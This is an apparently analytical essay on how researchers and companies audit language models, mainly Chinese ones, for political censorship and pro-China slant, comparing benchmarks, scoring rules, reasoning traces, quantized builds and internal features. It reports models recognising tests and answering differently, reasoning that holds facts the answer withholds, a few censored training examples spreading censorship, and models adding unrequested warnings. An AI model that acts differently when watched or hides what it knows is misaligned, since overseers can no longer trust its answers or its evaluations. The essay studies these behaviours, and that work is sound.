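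Claude Haiku and Kimi K3 differed on the controls, though both look careful in the first column. Haiku held back even on harmless claims, often because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge treated as weakening the claim. Kimi wrote most of the harmless posts but under a quarter of those critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted claims from state-backed outlets far more often than true criticism of China.

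Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of the 200 requests to Kimi for posts critical of China, which suggests a filter outside the model. The filter explains only part of the drop, because Kimi complied with about a third of the requests that weren't blocked, compared with 88% of those for harmless claims. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, treated the two control sets almost alike.

The two control sets differ in subject, but a post about mass detention is also an accusation, which a cautious model might hesitate over whatever government it targets. OpenAI's five models, which have no obvious reason to protect China, dropped by 12 to 18 points. Subtracting that from DeepSeek V4 Flash's 78-point drop leaves 60 to 66 points to explain.

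Small drops mean little because each set has only 50 claims. If a model reacts to a claim in the same way however the request is worded, the margin of error is about 19 points either way for Haiku's drop of 15, 16 points for Opus's −14, and only about 12 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Topic or tone

Frank proposes a test to distinguish refusals caused by censorship from those caused by caution. A censoring model should refuse a topic however politely the user asks, but a cautious one should answer the neutral question and refuse only when the wording becomes harsh. In Frank's data, Chinese models refused even the plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only at the two harshest levels of wording.

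The companion study also fits this pattern. Qwen3-8B refused all eight Tiananmen prompts but only one of the other 112, which covered 14 further political subjects. Its overall refusal rate of 7.5% doesn't show this concentration. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 questions in English, including the provocative ones about Tiananmen, but when asked in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Harsh wording can't explain the difference, since the English questions were just as harsh.

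There is less evidence that the test can identify caution. Phi-4 is the only example, with four refusals, and Frank found in the companion study that the automatic labels missed refusals, especially Phi's. The test also has only one question for each combination of its eight topics and four levels of tone, so an auditor would need several differently worded questions for each before trusting the pattern.

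Caution does not always depend on tone. Claude Haiku added warnings to harmless claims about the Olympics and economic growth. In Noels and colleagues' study, Gemini's default filters also refused requests because of their topic, blocking even neutral ones about American politicians. Censorship may also depend on tone if officials allow a subject as long as the user repeats approved terms.

The test would therefore be stronger if every topic and tone also had a version about another country. If a model refused the mildest question about Tiananmen but answered the harshest one about a comparable massacre elsewhere, its refusal would be hard to explain as mere caution. Researchers could also use the same set of questions to score slant instead of counting refusals, which is the only way to apply the test to the Qwen3.5 models. If one of these models gives the official account in reply to the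 most neutral question, the user's tone cannot have triggered it.

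## Current models under different test conditions

An auditor who scores both slant and refusals must still choose the questions, the languages, the answer format and a definition of "neutral". In autumn 2026, two companies made these choices differently and published results that give quite different impressions of Chinese models.

Vals AI, which sells evaluations of AI models, ran the broader test. Ozerov, who reported it in October, asked the models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Some questions asked for facts, some for opinions, and some for judgments about what should happen.

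### Twenty-five models in order

An answer shows a "pro-China lean" in this test if it agrees with official positions and narratives, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of values. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and mixed answers score zero.

Some answers could meet these conditions without any state influence. China's government says, correctly, that most countries recognise Beijing and not Taipei, so an accurate answer can agree with an official position. A model that favours strong government everywhere could also look pro-China. Ozerov is open about judging from a Western perspective, but a reader who doesn't share that perspective has no reason to treat zero as neutral.

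| Places | Models, from the strongest pro-China lean to the weakest |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | DeepSeek R1 (China), Qwen3.8 Max (China), Hy4 Preview (China), Kimi K3 (China), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China), GLM-5.3 (China) |
| 7–14 | Solar Pro 4 (South Korea), Step 5 Preview (China), MiniMax M3 (China), Laguna S 2.1 (US), Ling 3.1 Flash (China), Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (US), Gemini 4 Argon (US), MiMo V2.6 Pro (China) |
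| 15–25 | Mistral Large 4 (France), Muse Wonder Full (US), Command A Plus (Canada), Claude Opus 5.5 (US), Inkling (US), Kolibri-1 (Germany), Claude Fable 5.1 (US), GPT-6 Luna (US), GPT-6.1 Sol (US), GPT-6 Astra (US), Grok 4.7 (US) |

The models' order by strength of lean closely follows their developers' countries. If we pair each of the ten Chinese models with each of the 15 others, the Chinese model has the stronger lean in 142 of the 150 pairs. Ozerov stresses that the picture is complicated. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations and human rights organisations, while some models from outside China occasionally repeated official narratives.

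### Three ways to score a refusal

A refusal neither praises nor criticises the Chinese government, so an auditor has to decide what it is worth. Readers of Ozerov's chart can count refusals and other non-answers as zero, count them as +1, or exclude them. For a model that gave P pro-China and C critical answers to N questions and refused R of them, the first two scores are

S = (P − C + rR) / N

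where r is 0 or 1. If the auditor excludes refusals, the score is (P − C) / (N − R).

In this invented example, three models each receive 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Pro-China | 10 | 45 | 20 |
| Mixed | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Critical | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Score with refusals as zero | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Score with refusals as +1 | +0.50 | +0.15 | +0.60 |
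| Score without refusals | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

Scoring refusals as zero makes model B look the most pro-China and model A the least. Scoring them as +1 makes C look the most pro-China and B the least. Excluding them makes C look the most pro-China and A the least.

Counting refusals as zero treats silence about Tiananmen as neutral, so censoring the question doesn't count as bias. Counting them as +1 treats every refusal as favoring the Chinese government. The rubric in *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* comes close to this, because it lists refusing to answer on controversial topics as a form of bias. Excluding refusals assumes that the model would have answered those questions much like the others, which is unlikely if it refuses the most sensitive ones.

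How a study scores refusals matters most for DeepSeek. Ozerov found that its latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions. Scoring could also matter for some American models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly more prompts than DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Model Audit*. Models in that audit often cited a policy of non-interference when they refused questions about leaders from outside China. Scoring these refusals as +1 would count them as evidence of favour toward China.

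Models that answer differently can also have the same average score. A model scores zero if it gives 50 pro-China and 50 critical answers, if it gives 100 mixed answers or, under the first rule, if it refuses every question. Publishing the share of each kind of answer shows these differences and lets readers apply their own rule.

### The language of the question and the stated location

Most models, both Chinese and American, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. This agrees with the findings of Waight and colleagues, but the differences between languages were much larger for the Chinese models. Answers in Simplified Chinese were also slightly more favourable than those in Traditional Chinese. That difference was much larger when the models had to pick from a list of answers, so the size of a language effect also depends on the answer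 format.

Ozerov suspected that models infer who is asking from the language of a question, then answer as that person would probably expect. To test this, Vals AI added a system prompt stating that the model was working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. Another version, which mentioned a company but no location, is an important control because mentioning any company might make a model's answers more businesslike.

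Telling models that they were in the United States generally reduced their pro-China lean, and some models gave answers more favourable to China when the prompt named mainland China instead. If one sentence about location removes a slant, the model evidently has the information for a different answer, so ignorance can't explain the slant. But this doesn't prove that the developer steered the model. Models learn to give answers that please users, so a model may give the official account when the prompt suggests a mainland Chinese reader who would prefer it, even without any instruction about politics.

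The guess about the audience and one-sided training text are rival explanations of the language gap. If the guess explained the whole gap, the gap should disappear when the Chinese and English prompts both name an American company. If a large gap remained, the training text in each language would be the more likely cause. For a company that plans to use one of these models, a test without a system prompt may overstate the lean in an American office and understate it in a Chinese one.

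### Forced answers and models that notice a test

Vals AI also made the models answer only yes or no, and the results changed, sometimes substantially. Part of this change is mechanical, because every mixed answer, which would have scored zero, has to become a yes or a no. In the example above, model B's score could end up anywhere from −0.10 to +0.40, depending on how its 25 mixed answers split, even if its underlying leaning stayed the same.

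The forced format also led to much more evaluation awareness, meaning that models recognized they were being tested. They began to reason about which response was expected. Ozerov does not establish why, but a plausible reason is that few people ask a chatbot about Taiwan's status and demand a single word in a fixed format, so such a prompt looks like a questionnaire with a marking scheme.

Evaluation awareness has grown quickly in Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research measured evaluation awareness rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 39% for GLM 5.1. Chinese models had shown almost none only months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). In one instance of this awareness, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.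 These were safety tests, so the percentages may not apply to political questions.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the audit does not measure what ordinary users see. Suppose two models both give the official account in 60% of ordinary answers but in only 30% when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 39% of the audit questions as a test and the second recognises 60%, their audited rates will be 48% and 42%, a difference caused entirely by how often each recognises the test.

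A test could also overstate state influence. Chinese developers prepare their models for official tests with set questions and pass marks, so a model that recognises a political quiz might treat it as an official test and give more orthodox answers. An auditor could drop the answers in which a model mentions a test, but this might discard answers to the most sensitive questions, which are probably the easiest to recognise as tests. It would also miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Using real users' questions, in their original wording, is a better precaution.

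A yes-or-no test is more realistic for "decision models", which normally make forced choices and produce quick structured outputs for sorting and decision-making. Vals AI also tested models of this kind and found that Jev and others assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions.

Language models now do much of their work as agents inside a harness, a program that lets them carry out tasks such as writing and running code. When Vals AI ran Chinese models in two coding-agent harnesses, refusals, endorsements of official positions and pro-China lean typically fell. This may be because a harness's long technical instructions make a political question look like part of somebody's work, but that is a guess.

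A model that scores lower on direct questions may still produce work that isn't neutral. In some routine tasks only slightly related to politics, models including OpenAI's newest image model inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. An audit consisting only of questions about Taiwan would miss this.

### Aleph Alpha's balanced answers

On September 28, two weeks before Vals AI's report, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark whose results look far worse for Chinese models. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes the benchmark's 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Aleph Alpha sorted the answers by whether the model gave a balanced explanation, repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused.

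Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions that did not concern China, so they probably do not handle every subject badly. There were exceptions, such as when Qwen 3.6 was asked about censorship in the United States. It began with a fairly balanced account but ended by defending China's way of governing the internet.

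Vals AI and Aleph Alpha define a neutral answer differently. Vals AI averages scores on a scale from criticism to praise, so opposite answers cancel out. Aleph Alpha judges each answer separately, which prevents this, and counts a refusal against a model as much as propaganda. Jarvis AI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, so at most about a third of its answers could have been balanced. On Vals AI's scale, refusals scored as zero would move the same model's average toward the middle.

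If only mixed answers count as balanced, models A, B and C in the earlier example score 10%, 25% and 20%. Model A, which had the weakest pro-China lean when refusals counted as zero, now looks the worst, and B, which had the strongest, looks the best.

The difference may also explain why the order of two Western developers reversed between tests. Mistral's model did better than Anthropic's in Aleph Alpha's test, but Vals AI found a stronger pro-China lean in Mistral Large 4 than in either Claude model. One possible reason is that harsh criticism of China lowers a model's score for pro-China lean but does not make an answer balanced. Aleph Alpha and Vals AI also tested different models, which could also explain the reversal.

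The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can criticise the Chinese government in a quarter of its answers, as Ozerov's examples might suggest, and still give a balanced answer less than half the time.

### Facts and quoted propaganda

A third company used a much narrower definition of propaganda. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presents a test of 803 prompts drawn from English-language laws, news and research reports. Each prompt has a list of two to four facts that the answer should contain. The judge, Grok 4.7, can mark an answer as propaganda only by quoting a phrase in which the model adopts the Chinese state's account as its own. Describing the official position as the Party's view does not count.

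| Model | Fact score (0–5) | Answers with any propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B (US) | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Inkling (US) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | 3.65 | 0.3% |

The choice of prompts alone gives the percentages for the three Chinese models a margin of error of plus or minus two to three points, so DeepSeek and GLM are tied. GLM stated the required facts more often than Google's Gemma but also produced far more propaganda, so a test of knowledge and a test of slant would rank these two models in opposite orders. A refusal contains no required facts and no phrase to quote as propaganda, so it lowers a model's fact score without raising its propaganda rate.

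Under this definition, at least 78% of each Chinese model's answers were free of propaganda. In Aleph Alpha's test, at least 59% of each Chinese model's answers were not balanced. The two tests used different models and questions, but much of the contrast probably comes from the definitions, since an evasive answer without a slogan counts as free of propaganda but not as balanced.

### Who ran the tests, and who has checked them

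Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Days after the benchmark appeared, it presented Kolibri, a model for public administration and industry, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). Kolibri is not the most powerful open-weight reasoning model, according to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), but its advantages include its command of German and its compliance with European law. Buyers who distrust Chinese models are likely customers. Aleph Alpha has also agreed to form a transatlantic company with Cohere, the Canadian developer of Command A Plus.

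Vals AI has no model of its own in the ranking, but it benefits if customers believe that choosing a model requires detailed testing. The subtitle of Ozerov's report, "It's complicated", suits that commercial interest. Nous Research published its test to launch a version of Qwen that it had retrained to score better on such questions. In September, *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) announced a benchmark from another vendor, LatticeFlow AI, and called it the first independent framework of its kind.

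These interests could influence which questions a company picks, where it draws the line between balanced and slanted, and which figure it puts in the headline, but they don't make the results false. Publishing the test materials makes these choices easier to check. Nous Research released all its prompts, the required facts, the judge's instructions and the grading scripts, so a sceptic can rerun the test with another judge. Vals AI's ranking is also a partial check on Aleph Alpha, since it puts Kolibri in 20th place, well below the Chinese models, although five American models have an even weaker lean.

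No outside group appears to have rerun Vals AI's or Aleph Alpha's test, so the best available substitute is agreement between separate tests. Among the models that both Vals AI and Nous Research tested, Qwen had the strongest slant in both tests, counting two sizes of Qwen3.8 as one model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 came next, though the gap between them in Nous Research's test is within the margin of error. Mistral Large 4 and Inkling had much less slant. CEIAS, which doesn't sell models, also found more official framing in Mandarin than in English.

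The ranking of the Chinese developers is less stable. CEIAS singled out Kimi, which switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek, which did so in about a quarter. Those questions mostly concerned other countries, and the models were older. *Cross-Model Audit* includes only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, so it cannot show how they rank. Even a single model's refusal rate varies greatly between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions but only 22.5% of the prompts in *Model Audit*, which cover six countries.

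The China Media Project, a research group, tested models from ten companies for the Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. The agency is a Swedish government body that counters foreign influence, so it has no product to sell but has a political interest in the subject.

News coverage mainly adds information about how widely the models are used. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times, and its users include Airbnb and Uber. The article also says that Qwen is "programmed for censorship" and that its answers do not acknowledge the violent suppression of the Hong Kong protests in 2019. Missing answers alone cannot prove the deliberate steering that "programmed" implies. Qwen is also a family of models, so a gap in one version may not exist in the version a particular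 company uses.

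## Comparing versions of the same model

An auditor who finds a suspicious difference between developers' models can then compare versions of the same model, which keeps the company, its customers and most of the training text fixed. If one version gives the facts and another gives the official account, lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference.

### What the reasoning contains and the answer leaves out

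DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model. It writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and users can read both. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for material that appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They sent the model 646 requests in Chinese through DeepSeek's own programming interface. Each request asked for a comment on a social issue in China. The issues came from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives articles suppressed by Chinese authorities.

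R1 openly refused 12 requests (1.9%), returning an error message for four and an empty reply for eight. It deflected another 72 (11.1%), meaning that its reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but its answer contained none. Most deflections concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action, and they were more common for specific events than for general issues. R1 did not refuse or deflect on any of 20 control topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

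Twenty controls are too few, because even if R1 deflected on 11.1% of all topics, sensitive or not, it would have about a one in ten chance of deflecting on none of the 20. None of the controls concern China either, so they can't show whether R1 deflects only on sensitive Chinese topics or on harmless ones too.

The keyword test also doesn't show whether R1 knew the facts missing from its answer. The keywords come from the request, so a model that merely repeats the question in its reasoning will pass. A deflection on this measure shows only that R1 recognized the topic and then wrote about something else.

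Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the missing content by giving R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company, and treating V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. Words that often appeared only in V3's version include "objective", "dimension", "suggestion", "improve" and "transparency". Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that R1 avoids analysis and accountability. But V3 would also use several of these words if it sometimes reviewed the reasoning as a draft instead of turning it into an answer. A better test would list facts for each topic and count how many appear in R1's reasoning and how many in its answer.

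*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model made by Alibaba. Asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, QwQ wrote in its reasoning that students had gathered in April 1989 to mourn the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, that the government declared martial law, and that the army killed many people on June 3–4. It then wrote that it could not discuss China's internal affairs, and its answer included none of these details. The model plainly had the information. However, it refused this clearly on only 13 of 10,030 prompts, so the example is weak evidence of how QwQ usually behaves.

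### Hosted service and downloaded weights

*R1dacted* mainly studies the version of R1 that anyone can download. That version does not include DeepSeek's own filters, so any remaining censorship is in the weights.

Naseh and colleagues collected questions from Twitter, Reddit and GPT-4o on topics drawn from the China Digital Times archive. They removed every question that any of three American models treated as harmful, because refusing those might be ordinary caution. This step matters because OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics. The researchers then kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left about 10,030.

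R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% by construction, so it is not a useful estimate. For a second, more informative test, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics without selecting them based on R1's answers. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics and more than 90% on 86 of them. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

Few of these replies were refusals. In the main set, 97.3% were slanted answers that read like prepared statements. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 stated that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. R1 skipped its reasoning before these answers, so the comparison that Qiu and colleagues made would not have been possible here.

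Comparing R1 with V3 helps show when R1 acquired this behaviour. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model, but V3 censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. This somewhat exaggerates the gap between the models, because the set includes only questions that R1 censored. But R1 also censored nearly all the new questions on most topics, so selection cannot explain much of the gap. One-sided pretraining text would have affected both models, so most of R1's censorship probably comes from post-training.

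The results in other languages also fit this. Naseh and colleagues translated the questions and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate is not comparable because they selected the questions in English. If R1 had simply absorbed its slant from Chinese web pages, the rate would probably have fallen more steeply outside Chinese.

### Why Amazon's copy looked normal

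These results seem to contradict Arbabi and Kerschbaum, who found that the copy of R1 on Amazon's platform did not stand out on questions about China. The findings may differ partly because the studies used different methods to select questions and different criteria for a positive result.

Two methods can give different results for the same answers, and both results can be correct. Suppose that a copy of R1 gives the official line on 45 of 100 questions and ordinary answers to the other 55. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's median judge score would be zero, so they would not flag the model. Naseh and colleagues would keep only the 45 censored questions and record a rate of 100%.

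The embedding score is an average, so 45 unusual answers should raise it, but the size of the increase depends on how unusual they are. A scripted answer about Taiwan shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with an ordinary answer about Taiwan, whereas "I cannot answer that question" shares almost nothing with it. Refusals on DeepSeek's own service may therefore raise the score more than slanted answers from the weights do.

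This does not fully reconcile the studies, because R1 also censored nearly all of the new questions that Naseh and colleagues had chosen without looking at its answers. If Amazon's copy had censored Arbabi and Kerschbaum's questions at that rate, its median would have been high. Those questions may have covered milder topics, or Amazon may have run the model with different settings or a different system prompt. Sending the 2,880 new questions to both copies would be a simple test. Until someone does this, the normal answers on Amazon are not good evidence that the weights are free of censorship.

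Qiu and colleagues also suggest that they found much less censorship than Naseh and colleagues did because *R1dacted* tested smaller "distilled" models, which may have stricter moderation. DeepSeek made these by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. But the high rates in *R1dacted* come from the full R1, and the six distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the same questions. The wording of the requests is a more likely reason. Qiu and colleagues' request, "Please comment on this social issue", invites a general essay, while Naseh and colleagues asked direct questions. When Naseh and colleagues instead asked R1 to summarise or translate censored articles, they found no censorship.

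QwQ shows the opposite pattern to R1. The downloaded model answered almost everything, but Alibaba's official website censored many of the same prompts, so most of QwQ's censorship happens outside the weights. An auditor who tested only the websites might conclude that DeepSeek and Alibaba censor in the same way, and would then give the wrong advice about one of the models to a company that planned to run them on its own computers.

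### Finding forbidden topics without a list

All these studies start from topics already known to be sensitive. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a program that searches for such topics on its own, much as a search engine discovers web pages by following links.

The program starts with a vague phrase, "a sensitive topic", and uses a prompting technique that leads the model to list related subjects it avoids. After the program removes duplicates, the model writes six ordinary requests about each new subject, and the program submits them normally. A subject counts as forbidden if at least half of these attempts fail. The program then uses each forbidden subject to start another list. The check is necessary because a model may report restrictions it doesn't have, as the Oversight Board found when it asked models to explain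 their refusals.

Rager and colleagues first tried this on Tulu 3, whose developer has published its safety training data. According to their table, the program found 30 of the 36 kinds of request that Tulu learned to refuse, and asking the model for its restrictions found 28. The program's advantage was much greater on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Asking found none of that model's restrictions on Chinese politics, but the program found refusals in 11 categories, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship.

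That DeepSeek model is a distilled model built on Meta's Llama 3.3. The original Llama refused none of the 11 categories, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's further training. *R1dacted* reports that a distilled Llama of the same size censored only 0.15% of the questions. Both results can be true because Rager and colleagues record whether a category contains any forbidden subject, not how many ordinary questions the model refuses. A program that searches for refusals can find a few in every category even if the model answers nearly everything else.

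### Two builds of R1-1776

The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1-1776. Rager and colleagues searched two builds of the 70-billion-parameter version, one that stored each weight in 16 bits and one that used 8. The 8-bit build was made by quantization, a common form of compression that rounds the weights so that the model needs about half the memory.

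The compressed build refused ten groups of topics that the full build answered. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full build described pro-democracy demonstrations led by students, intellectuals and workers. The compressed build skipped its reasoning step and responded that it could not answer.

Perplexity's retraining probably covered up the original behaviour without erasing it, so that small rounding errors in the weights were enough to bring it back. Rounding cannot have taught the model a policy on Chinese politics. The model had the information about Tiananmen before compression, so the refusal is not a sign of ignorance. The study compares only one pair of builds, so it doesn't show how often compression has this effect.

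Perplexity had tested the full version of the model but was running the compressed one for its customers. An engineer at the company confirmed this, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. An auditor who tested the live service before then would have found an American company's model refusing to discuss Tiananmen, and might have accused the company of deliberate steering even though it had paid to remove that behaviour.

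### Looking for differences inside two models

Researchers can also study what happens inside an open-weight model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers try to break these down into features, which are patterns that recur when the text concerns a particular thing, such as Paris, rudeness or computer code. A feature can be strong, weak or absent at any point in the text.

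Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used features to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran both models on the same web pages and chat conversations and recorded the activations from a middle layer. They then trained a separate program, called a crosscoder, to rebuild both sets of activations from one dictionary of about 131,000 features. They reserved parts of the dictionary for features that only one model could use:

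Llama's activations ≈ Σ_shared f_i a_i + Σ_Llama only f_i a_i

Qwen's activations ≈ Σ_shared f_i b_i + Σ_Qwen only f_i b_i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, and a_i and b_i are the patterns that represent it in Llama and Qwen. Only about 200 features can be active at a time, so the program has to find patterns that each explain a lot about the activations. The two models have different internal layouts, so their activations cannot be compared number by number, but the same dictionary can describe both.

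A language model then labelled the features from the texts that activated them most strongly. Most of the features reserved for one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. But Jiralerspong and Bricken found one among Qwen's features that they associate with alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. They also found one among Llama's for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is uniquely good or important.

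### The 30-prompt test

A label is only a guess about what a feature does, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the two main features by strengthening or weakening each one while the models answered 30 prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how closely each answer followed the narrative in question on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings are shown as percentages, so the lowest possible score is 20%.

Strengthening the Party feature made Qwen's answers follow official Chinese narratives more closely, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The answers remained coherent, and the same changes had almost no effect on Llama. The weakening result is more important because it means the feature must have been contributing to the official slant of Qwen's ordinary answers. The strengthening result is less informative, since almost any model might produce propaganda if researchers push it hard enough.

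Strengthening the American feature turned a balanced answer from Llama into an assertion of American superiority, while Qwen stayed at the minimum of 20%. Weakening it had no interpretable effect. Llama can therefore produce American exceptionalism, but there is little sign that this feature affects its normal answers.

The researchers also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found another Party feature in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so the finding is not independent confirmation. GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. When the researchers strengthened it, the model treated even a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as a copyright problem. Finding this feature shows that the method can detect company policies nobody was looking for. The political features were less surprising because Jiralerspong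 and Bricken expected them from earlier work.

When they repeated the training, they found the Party feature in all five runs, the American one in four, and some of the narrower Chinese ones in only two or three. They make no claim about whether developers trained these features in or the models absorbed them from data. A feature found only in Qwen doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept. Llama can describe the Party's positions well, but it has no matching internal pattern that pushes its answers toward them.

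### Do the models have the facts they withhold?

Frank also trained probes, which are simple programs that learn to sort prompts into two groups using a model's activations. The probes separated 24 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics from 24 controls with 100% accuracy, but this result was uninformative. With thousands of activations and only 48 prompts, a probe could sort the prompts perfectly even after Frank shuffled the labels at random.

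A harder test was to train the probe on five topics and try it on a sixth. Accuracy was between 94% and 100% for eight models, compared with about 50% with shuffled labels. So the models represent something that the sensitive topics have in common. This may be political sensitivity, as Frank argues, but it may partly be the subject of China, because the controls were about other subjects.

A model can recognise a sensitive topic without censoring it, so an audit that found a "Tiananmen detector" inside a model would have found nothing unusual. The probe worked almost perfectly on Microsoft's Phi-4. The Chinese model Yi-1.5-9B also appeared to recognise the sensitive prompts but refused none of them in English, although Frank left it out of the main results because of problems with the data.

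Frank then suppressed the pattern associated with sensitive topics in four models. According to the paper's abstract, this eliminated censorship and produced accurate answers in most of them. The published counts for the three successful models show a much smaller change. Accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 to 17, and answers that evaded the question in a way that suited the Party fell from six to four. A difference of two answers could easily be chance. The many accurate answers the models gave before the intervention are better evidence of knowledge.

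After the same change, the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, produced invented history, substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Only 1% of its answers were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing the facts and the censorship together, so suppressing one damages the other. An auditor who relied on this experiment alone could not tell whether Qwen3-8B contained the facts.

Casademunt and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the two Qwen3 models had learned facts they usually got wrong. The models sometimes stated these facts correctly. When the researchers also showed the models their own answers and asked which were false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored one, which would be hard if they had never learned the facts. The questions covered only well-known topics, so both models could still not have learned more obscure facts.

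### Knowledge, location and intent

The comparisons provide different kinds of evidence, but none of them establishes all three things needed to support an accusation of deliberate steering.

| Comparison | Did the model have the facts? | Where does the distortion arise? | Did somebody intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | Yes, if the reasoning states facts that the answer omits | After the reasoning, in the weights or a filter | Not shown |
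| Service and downloaded weights | Yes, if the weights answer correctly | In the service if only the service censors; in the weights if both do | Likely for a filter, since somebody has to install it |
| Two builds of one model | Yes, if either build answers correctly | In whatever changed between the builds | Not shown; compression can cause it by accident |
| Features and probes | Sometimes | In a pattern that affects the answers | Not shown; American models have political features too |

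A few training examples might be enough to cause a broad pattern of censorship in a model's weights. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and it also began to censor other Chinese topics. A developer could in principle include that many censored answers without noticing, for instance by training a new model on an older model's answers. The 96 topics that R1 censors therefore don't prove that DeepSeek had a list of 96 forbidden topics.

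But it is hard to believe that DeepSeek failed to notice the result. R1 gave set political answers to nearly every question on most of these topics, far more often than V3 did, and the company released it anyway. Models that share R1's pretraining behave normally. Taken together, the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek deliberately steered R1 in post-training, or at least decided to leave the behaviour in place. The labelling rules that China's Interim Measures require could settle the question, but the Measures don't give outside auditors the right to see them.

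## Government tests and the case for a common standard

Governments also test models for political content. American officials have measured how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and China requires developers to check that their own models refuse forbidden questions. A model can pass the Chinese test by doing what foreign auditors count as distortion, so simply combining the two tests would not produce a common standard.

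### American tests of Chinese models

By July 2025, the US State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). On September 30, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek that included political content. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

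The political test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. With 190 questions, the margin of error on the English difference could be as large as four points, so that difference may be due to chance, but the Chinese difference is too large for chance to explain.

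CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's service cannot explain the result.

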